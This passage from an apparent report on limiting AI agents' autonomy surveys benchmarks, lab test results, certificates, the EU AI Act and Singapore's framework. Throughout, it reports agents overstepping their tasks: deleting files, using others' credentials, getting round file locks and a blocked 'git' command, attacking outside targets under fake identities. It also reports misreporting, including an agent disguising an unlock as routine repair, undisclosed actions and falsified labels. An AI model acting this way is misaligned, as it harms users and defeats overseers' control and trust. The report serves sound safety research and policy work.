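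Training on long tasks may make the problem worse. Moonshot, the Chinese company that developed Kimi K3, reported that the model was excessively proactive when it met minor problems or unclear requests, and suspected that this training was the reason.

Developers often combine training with instructions. OpenAI trains Astra to follow a confirmation policy, a set of instructions on when the agent must get the user's approval, for example before some purchases. OpenAI tested the policy in simulated office software, on tasks that had ambiguous instructions but could always be completed safely. Without the policy, the older GPT-5.6 Sol caused a harmful outcome, such as an unauthorised payment or a data leak, in 18.8% of cases. The policy cut that to 8.0%. Astra's rate was 3.4% without the policy, already lower than Sol's rate with it, and 3.0% with the policy.

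That progress may not carry over to the next version. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September, less than four weeks after it published those results. *GPT-6.1 Astra Pulled Over Deceptive AI Behavior* (Cross, 2026) reports that the model had acted without users' permission in internal tests and did not accurately disclose what it had done.

### Tests of whether agents exceed their task

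*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces 500 scenarios in which a user makes a harmless request that the agent can complete without overstepping. In one, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder containing two junk files, some project files and the only copy of a set of production passwords. The agent oversteps if it deletes the passwords. Fixed rules, rather than another AI, check the record of each run for actions like this.

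In about 7,500 trials of four coding agents with several underlying models, how often an agent overstepped depended more on the harness than on the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code with permission checks disabled, but in only 1.1% in OpenHands, a harness that asks before continuing. OpenHands also completed slightly more tasks on average, though its figures exclude runs that timed out. People rechecked a sample and found that about a quarter of the runs the rules had flagged were acceptable. Nearly all of these had been flagged because of a fault in one type of scenario.

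Qu and colleagues also compared otherwise identical prompts with and without a statement of what the agent was allowed to do. On 76 scenarios in Claude Code, one model never overstepped with the statement but did so in 17.1% of runs without it. Two other models each overstepped in 3.9% of runs with the statement, and in 15.8% and 21.1% without it. For the first model, the difference was only 2.6 percentage points in the larger set, where the scenarios also varied in other ways. A benchmark that spells out the limits may therefore make agents look more restrained than they are with ordinary users, who seldom list what is off-limits.

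Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, took 100 real coding sessions, cut each one partway through, and had an AI play the user from there. They steered each session into three situations with three models:

- The user asks only "how" and "why" questions. Kimi K3 edited files anyway in 31 of 100 sessions, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 15 and GPT-5.6 Terra in 6. Some of these edits changed only comments or documentation.
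- The agent's login fails while a colleague's login sits in a nearby file. The models used the colleague's login in between 1 and 6 sessions out of 100, though in some sessions they never came across it.
- The file the agent has to edit is locked. The models tried to get round the lock in 87 to 94 sessions out of 100.

An agent could reasonably mistake a locked file for a fault, so Lim and Neo repeated the third situation with a written project rule against editing read-only files or changing their permissions. GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped completely. Kimi K3 still broke the rule in 13 sessions. In one, it noted the rule in its reasoning and continued, "I need to work around it."

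Without the rule, an agent can describe its work in a way that hides the problem. In one session, Terra found that someone had deliberately locked the file. It removed the lock and described each step as a routine permission repair, then worked through another sixty messages without telling the user about the unlock. A developer who skimmed that log would probably have approved it.

OpenAI's tests compare how two of its models behave when they encounter an obstacle. The first three rows of the table show results at the models' highest reasoning effort.

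| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tries to get round an automatic reviewer's refusal | 5% | 0% |
| Looks for another route after a warning or an access error | 64% | 19% |
| Attacks a planted shortcut when the assigned task is nearly impossible | 55.4% | 0% |
| Serious overreach in re-run internal coding tasks | 0.135% | 0.063% |

For the last row, OpenAI took 54,218 past tasks from its own staff, had each model redo the final turn with simulated tools, and used another model to flag actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to. Astra had 34 flags and Sol had 73, but Astra was flagged more often for searching for login credentials. In one of Astra's flagged cases, which closely resembles the invented payment service example, a user asked for an emergency deployment from an unreviewed branch of the code. A safeguard allowed deployments only from the main branch,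 and Astra edited the deployment script to make an exception.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found much higher rates in a harder test. It gave Astra difficult simulated hacking challenges in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra went after outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, sometimes by offering malicious code to open-source projects under fake identities. When the instructions ruled it out more explicitly, Astra did so in 2 of 500 runs. Astra often asked for permission first but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages, whereas a harness that requires approval would have kept it waiting.

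Across these tests, a clear written limit usually reduces overreach a great deal, far more than the Replit incident alone would suggest. It still sometimes fails, so a company can't treat it as a guarantee.

### Behaviour under test and in use

A model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. In OpenAI's re-run coding tasks, Astra's reasoning mentioned a possible test in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, counted such remarks in 41.1% to 50.6% of its samples from Astra, depending on reasoning effort. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it had found were not substantial evidence either way.

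OpenAI also compared only the tasks in which neither model had mentioned a test, and Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. This makes it less likely that test awareness explains the whole improvement, but a model can recognise a test without mentioning it in its reasoning. Test awareness could also make results look worse, because an agent that believes its surroundings are fake might attack targets it would leave alone in real use. AISI couldn't tell how far this explained its results.

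Using real sessions reduces the problem. An AI judge rated Lim and Neo's continued sessions about as realistic as the originals, and much more realistic than scenarios invented by an AI. In 900 sessions, no model stated that it was in a test, and only five raised the possibility.

Monitoring real use avoids artificial tests. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, an earlier version of its current model, Anthropic reports incidents in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, and describes them as attempts to finish the user's task rather than to pursue a separate goal. An agent's job usually takes many completions, so the share of jobs with an incident could be higher, up to 0.4% if each job takes 40 completions. The reported rate also excludes any incidents the monitoring missed.

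### Learning low impact from examples

Training might spare designers from choosing the baseline, distance measure and weight of a formal impact penalty. People could compare pairs of finished jobs and mark which one changed more than it had to. A model could learn to predict these judgements, and its predictions could serve as the penalty in the agent's training. An agent might similarly learn mildness from examples of people who stopped once the work was good enough.

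Training an agent to stay within its task is a step towards limiting its impact, but the two aims differ. If a developer orders a rewrite of the whole refund module, an agent that carries it out has a high impact but stays within its task. An agent that deletes one unneeded log file without being asked has a low impact but oversteps. The current tests measure whether an agent oversteps.

Good evidence that an agent has learned low impact would have to come from tests with kinds of side effects that its training never included. Some of these should be changes that people wouldn't mind, since low impact covers those too. The prompts shouldn't state the limits. The agent would also have to keep finishing its work, since an agent that does nothing causes no side effects. To test mildness, the testers should make the honest route fail repeatedly and see whether the agent turns to more extreme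 methods.

OpenAI's planted-shortcut test comes close to this last experiment. OpenAI wrote the test after its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company, during similar challenges. It says it built no training tasks to target the test. Astra left the shortcuts alone even though it solved only 1.3% of the assigned problems, which is some evidence that penalties on other tasks taught it a more general restraint. But the test covers only two planted services, and in the warnings test Astra still looked for a workaround in 19% of runs.

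An agent trained on judgements predicted by a learned model may exploit errors in those predictions, which is the problem that mild optimization is meant to solve. A coding agent could learn ways to make a large change look small, such as altering one shared setting that many functions read. Testers should therefore check whether the agent's restraint survives further training and harder search.

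### What a learned limit can't guarantee

A learned limit has no ceiling like the quantilizer's, so testers can calculate only a statistical upper bound on how often the model fails. One of Apollo's set-ups asked Astra to label data and explained the harm that inaccurate labels would do. Astra falsified no labels in 20,000 runs, so testers could be 95% confident that the true rate was below about 0.015% (3/20,000), but only for that set-up. When the prompt didn't explain the harm, Astra falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. In AISI's test, rewording the scope made overreach about 30 times as common.

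The reply is that a rule covers only what its writer foresaw. Lim and Neo recount an incident from Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos 5, in which a security check blocked the command "git" and the model got past it by renaming the command. A second rule could block that trick, but the model might then find another. A model that took the block as a reason to stop and ask would need no further rules. No rule blocked the planted shortcuts either, yet Astra left them alone.

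This is a good argument for training restraint as well as enforcing rules, but a weaker one for relying on training alone. Three recent models tried to get around a lock on a file about nine times in ten when no written rule forbade it. In the invented payment service, the harness can hold the deployment, where one failure could reach every customer. Training then has to cover the many smaller choices that nobody wrote a rule for, such as whether to ask about rounding at step 3.

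## Certificates, standards and laws that limit autonomy

A company that makes its coding agent wait for approval before deploying code can drop that rule without its customers knowing. Certificates, standards and laws let outsiders set or check such limits. So far they mostly restrict permissions or require some form of human oversight, and the clearest attempt to cap autonomy itself is still a proposal.

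### Autonomy certificates

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng and colleagues propose an autonomy certificate, a digital document that states the highest level at which an agent may operate. The levels are their five user roles, from operator to observer. Each certificate covers one set of technical specifications (such as the model, prompts and tools) and one operating environment. The procedure has four steps:

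1. The developer writes an "autonomy case", which argues from evidence that the agent behaves at a particular level and no higher. It follows the form of a safety case, so it sets out objectives, arguments that the agent meets them, the evidence, and the conditions under which the case holds.
2. The developer gives the case to a third party, along with a working agent deployed privately for testing. The third party could be a government agency such as AISI, a nonprofit such as METR, or a company.
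3. The third party runs its own private tests against the objectives in the case.
4. If the agent passes, the third party issues a certificate for that level. The certificate is stored with the agent's metadata, where other developers and other agents can read it. If the agent fails, the developer has to revise the agent or the case.

A change to the specifications or the environment can invalidate the certificate. For example, a new tool that can alter a database creates new situations in which the agent may need approval. The developer then repeats the procedure, which can be faster if the change is minor.

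A developer might seek an approver-level certificate for the version of the invented coding agent that asks for approval. The developer's case could be that nothing deploys until a person has approved the current code, with the harness's approval rule and trial-run records as evidence. The tester would look for ways around the rule, such as a repository branch that deploys automatically.

The consultant level is one step below the approver level in autonomy, but its certificate is harder to verify. At the approver level, the harness can hold the deployment, and a tester can inspect the code that does this. At the consultant level, the model has to recognise when to ask for the user's preferences, so the tester can only sample its behaviour. If the agent asks in all 300 test jobs where it should, the tester can be 95% confident that it fails to ask in no more than about 1% of similar jobs.

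Feng and colleagues' assisted evaluation doesn't solve this problem, because it tests how much help an agent needs, while a certificate has to show how much the agent will do without help.

### Certified agents in use

Anthropic concludes from its usage data that an agent's autonomy in practice is "co-constructed by the model, the user, and the product". The model may stop to ask a question, the user may switch off approvals, and the product sets the defaults. Anthropic therefore argues that pre-release tests can't fully describe how an agent will behave. Certificates have the same limitation because they cover the model and parts of the product but not the user.

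Suppose the version that asks before deploying is certified at the approver level, and the developer later turns on automatic approval, as many experienced users of Claude Code do. The agent now deploys without asking, but the renewal rule doesn't clearly apply because the model, prompts, tools and environment haven't changed. If approval settings counted as technical specifications, every user who changed one would void the certificate. Having the harness refuse any setting above the certified level would be more practical.

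That still wouldn't make the developer read what the agent proposes. Feng and colleagues also count another AI as a possible user, so a certificate meant to guarantee human review must require the approver to be a person.

Even with these gaps, a certificate would help developers who combine agents from different suppliers. Feng and colleagues point out that a system of only operator-level agents would stall, because every agent would wait for instructions. A system of only observer-level agents might communicate so little that it would be hard to steer or audit.

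### The EU AI Act

The definition of an AI system in the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers machine-based systems designed to operate with "varying levels of autonomy", but the Act sets no maximum level. Article 14 requires providers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, guard against relying on it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it.

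Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that human review be possible, but it specifies when review must happen only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. In that case, with some exemptions, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it.

Article 14 also requires oversight to be commensurate with the system's level of autonomy. This would be circular if autonomy meant only the absence of oversight, since adding oversight would reduce the autonomy that required it. The rule makes more sense if autonomy means how much a system could do alone, so that a more capable system needs stronger oversight, but then capability is again part of the definition.

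Companies don't have to comply with Article 14 yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed most duties for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A system already on the market before the date that applies to it must comply only if its design later changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. Developers update agents so often that few are likely to stay exempt for long.

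Article 14 applies only to high-risk systems, and the invented coding agent would probably never be one. A system can count as high-risk by being a safety component, but the European Union has narrowed that term to systems intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. It excludes systems that serve only automation, user assistance or service efficiency. If the agent is not covered, Article 14 would not require the company to keep either the review of the plan or the review before deployment.

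For most of the listed uses, providers assess their own compliance. Outside assessors mainly handle some biometric systems and regulated products. The 2026 amendment gives these assessors a set of codes for the technologies they are qualified to assess, and one code covers emerging technologies "including Agentic AI". An assessor can therefore specialise in agents, but the code includes no test of autonomy.

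### Singapore's framework and OWASP's advice

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) has issued guidance specifically for agents. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a notice from the country's digital ministry, announced it in January, and IMDA published version 1.5 in May. Compliance is voluntary, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

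IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) separates permissions from autonomy more clearly than the AI Act does. An agent's "action-space" is the range of actions its tools and permissions allow. Its autonomy is the degree to which it can decide how to pursue a goal, which depends on its instructions and on how much people are involved. In IMDA's example, one version of a software engineering agent can browse the web and modify files, but must get approval at each step or follow a fixed procedure. Another version can only read files, but can search them freely.

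The framework recommends separately limiting action-space through least privilege and autonomy through a standard procedure that the agent must follow. The procedure reduces the agent's freedom to choose its steps but doesn't add any reviews. An agent that follows a 40-step script would satisfy the autonomy recommendation even if nobody reviewed its work before deployment.

IMDA separately advises organisations to require human approval for high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions, and to let users add their own checkpoints. It prefers controls built into the software to instructions in a prompt, and suggests refusing an action by default when the person who should approve it can't be reached.

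Companies have applied these ideas in different ways. In one of IMDA's case studies, the software company Dayos sorts its internal IT requests by severity, reversibility and whether human review is practical:

- About 60%, such as password resets, go through without an engineer. The person who made the request confirms the agent's proposal, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks.
- About 30%, such as failed connections between systems, get a diagnosis from the agent, but an engineer must approve the fix.
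- The remaining 10%, including production deployments, are off-limits to the agent.

Dayos limits autonomy in the middle group and permissions in the last group. Under its rules, the hypothetical coding agent would lose permission to deploy.

Tencent's coding assistant, CodeBuddy, requires the user's approval before it edits a file, and that approval expires at the end of the session. Approval for a shell command can be permanent for a project or command. Since shell commands can do far more damage than most edits, the longer-lasting approval covers the riskier action. CodeBuddy partly makes up for this by prompting the user again when a previously approved kind of command looks suspicious.

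IMDA also recommends auditing the reviewers. If they rarely reject or change anything, or respond very quickly, they may be approving requests without reading them. A low rejection rate is weak evidence on its own. If 1 in 100 of the coding agent's requests is bad, there is a 13% chance that a set of 200 contains no bad requests (0.99^200), and even a perfect reviewer would then reject nothing. An auditor could learn more by planting 20 requests known to be bad. A reviewer as inattentive as the testers in Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands would refuse about three of them, while a careful reviewer would refuse nearly all.

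OWASP's advice is stricter about approvals. In slides hosted on the website of the US standards agency NIST, Sotiropoulos recommends strict tool scopes, sandboxing, "per-action approval" and logs that show where everything came from. Tool scopes and sandboxing restrict permissions, while per-action approval restricts autonomy. This is OWASP's advice, not a NIST requirement.

| Instrument | Status | Limit on permissions | Required or recommended reviews | Limit on autonomy as such | Who checks |
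|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy certificate | Proposal | None, but a new tool can trigger renewal | Depends on the level | A maximum level | A third party |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Law, but not yet applicable | None | People must be able to oversee and stop the system | None, but more autonomy calls for more oversight | Usually the provider, then regulators |
| Singapore's framework | Voluntary | Least privilege | Approval at significant checkpoints | Fixed procedures | The organisation itself |
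| OWASP's slides | Voluntary | Tool scopes and sandboxes | Approval of each action | None | The organisation itself |

### Whether to ban fully autonomous agents

Mitchell and colleagues (2025) go further than any of these instruments and argue that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents. According to Anthropic's summary, their reason is that risk increases with autonomy. One way this can happen, according to Feng and colleagues, is that simple errors can compound over many steps when there is no user to intervene. Under a ban, regulators also would not need to predict which unsupervised agents will cause harm.

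The main objection is that autonomy alone is a poor measure of harm, since some of the most independent agents do harmless work. Feng and colleagues agree that the risks of a fully autonomous agent may outweigh the benefits in most cases, but they allow two exceptions. One is an agent in a closed environment, such as a simulation, where its actions can't affect the outside world. The other is a task on which human intervention demonstrably makes the results worse, for instance because the information is too complex for people to follow.

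A supporter of the ban could answer that a closed environment only restricts the agent's permissions, and the developer can lift that restriction later. An agent built for a copy of the payment service might need only new login details to work on the real one.

But this answer also shows why a ban on development would be hard to enforce. The version of the coding agent that asks for approval and the version that runs freely use the same model, so a law couldn't ban the model behind one without banning the other. It would have to ban a way of running the model, and any programmer with access to a capable model can write a loop that never asks for approval. A ban on using such agents in settings like hospitals or payment systems would be easier to enforce, because regulators could identify an organisation to inspect.

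### Whether to require approval of every action

Anthropic argues that it is too early to mandate specific ways of supervising agents, and that requiring people to approve every action would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". It says that experienced users shift from approving individual actions to monitoring the agent, and that step-by-step approval becomes less practical as tasks get longer. It wants rules to focus on whether people can monitor an agent effectively and intervene.

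Anthropic sells agents, so it has an interest in lighter rules, but Yan's experiment with simulated office work supports part of its argument. People asked to approve every action let through about 40% of the overreaches.

The best reply is that the power to intervene is of little use when a single step does the damage. If the coding agent takes a step every 30 seconds, a developer who is watching has only that long to notice a bad edit at step 39 before step 40 deploys it. It is also hard to check that someone is "in a position to" intervene. Testers can confirm that the stop button works, but they can't tell from the logs whether anyone was watching. Anthropic's evidence comes mostly from software engineering, where people can test results before releasing them. Anthropic acknowledges that people may supervise agents differently in fields where checking the work takes as much expertise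 as doing it.

A rule could require approval only for high-stakes or irreversible actions, as IMDA recommends. In Anthropic's sample, 0.8% of actions were irreversible. At that rate, an agent that takes 1,000 actions a day would need about eight approvals a day for irreversible actions. Anthropic's argument against requiring approval for every action is much weaker when applied to a rule like this. It is difficult to decide which actions count, and Feng and colleagues warn that an agent may not be able to identify them reliably. A regulator could avoid relying on the agent's judgement by naming the actions in advance, such as production deployments and payments above a set amount.

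Anthropic's preferred standard also needs to define intervention. If an off-switch is enough, the standard would permit agents at Feng and colleagues' highest level of autonomy, which Mitchell and colleagues want nobody to build. The standard would rule those agents out if people must also be able to redirect an agent while it works.

### Who could audit the limits

The company that supplies a model usually can't see enough to audit how its customers use it. Anthropic, for example, can't follow its API customers' whole sessions. It estimates that 80% of their tool calls come from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or human approval. But Claude inferred whether safeguards were present from the context of each call, and privacy rules prevent Anthropic's staff from inspecting the underlying data by hand.

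The company that runs the agent has better records. An outside auditor could start by reading the harness's code for its approval settings, as Cihon and colleagues did, without having to run anything. To find out how the agent worked in practice, the auditor would also need:

- the versions of the model, prompts, tools and harness settings, with the date and author of every change;
- the full trace of each run, including actions that the harness blocked;
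- a record of each review, showing what the reviewer saw, how long the decision took, which version of the work it covered, and whether the reviewer was a person or an AI;
- the results of any planted requests.

For the coding agent, these records would show the longest run without review, any code deployed without approval, and any period when approvals were switched off. The agent must not be able to edit them. In another of IMDA's case studies, the data privacy company Terminal 3 records its payroll agent's steps, including blocked ones, in a tamper-proof ledger.

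Regulators can force companies to hand over such records. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises most AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. It can demand access to these systems, order companies to retain documents, inspect their premises, question staff and appoint independent auditors. But an order to retain documents can't recover a trace that the harness never recorded. The AI Act will require high-risk systems to keep logs automatically, but that duty has been postponed along with Article 14.

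The AI Office's authority over these systems doesn't cover a company that only uses another provider's agent. If the invented payment company bought its coding agent, a national authority would be responsible for checking how the company used it. If the agent weren't high-risk, that authority would have no Article 14 duty to enforce.
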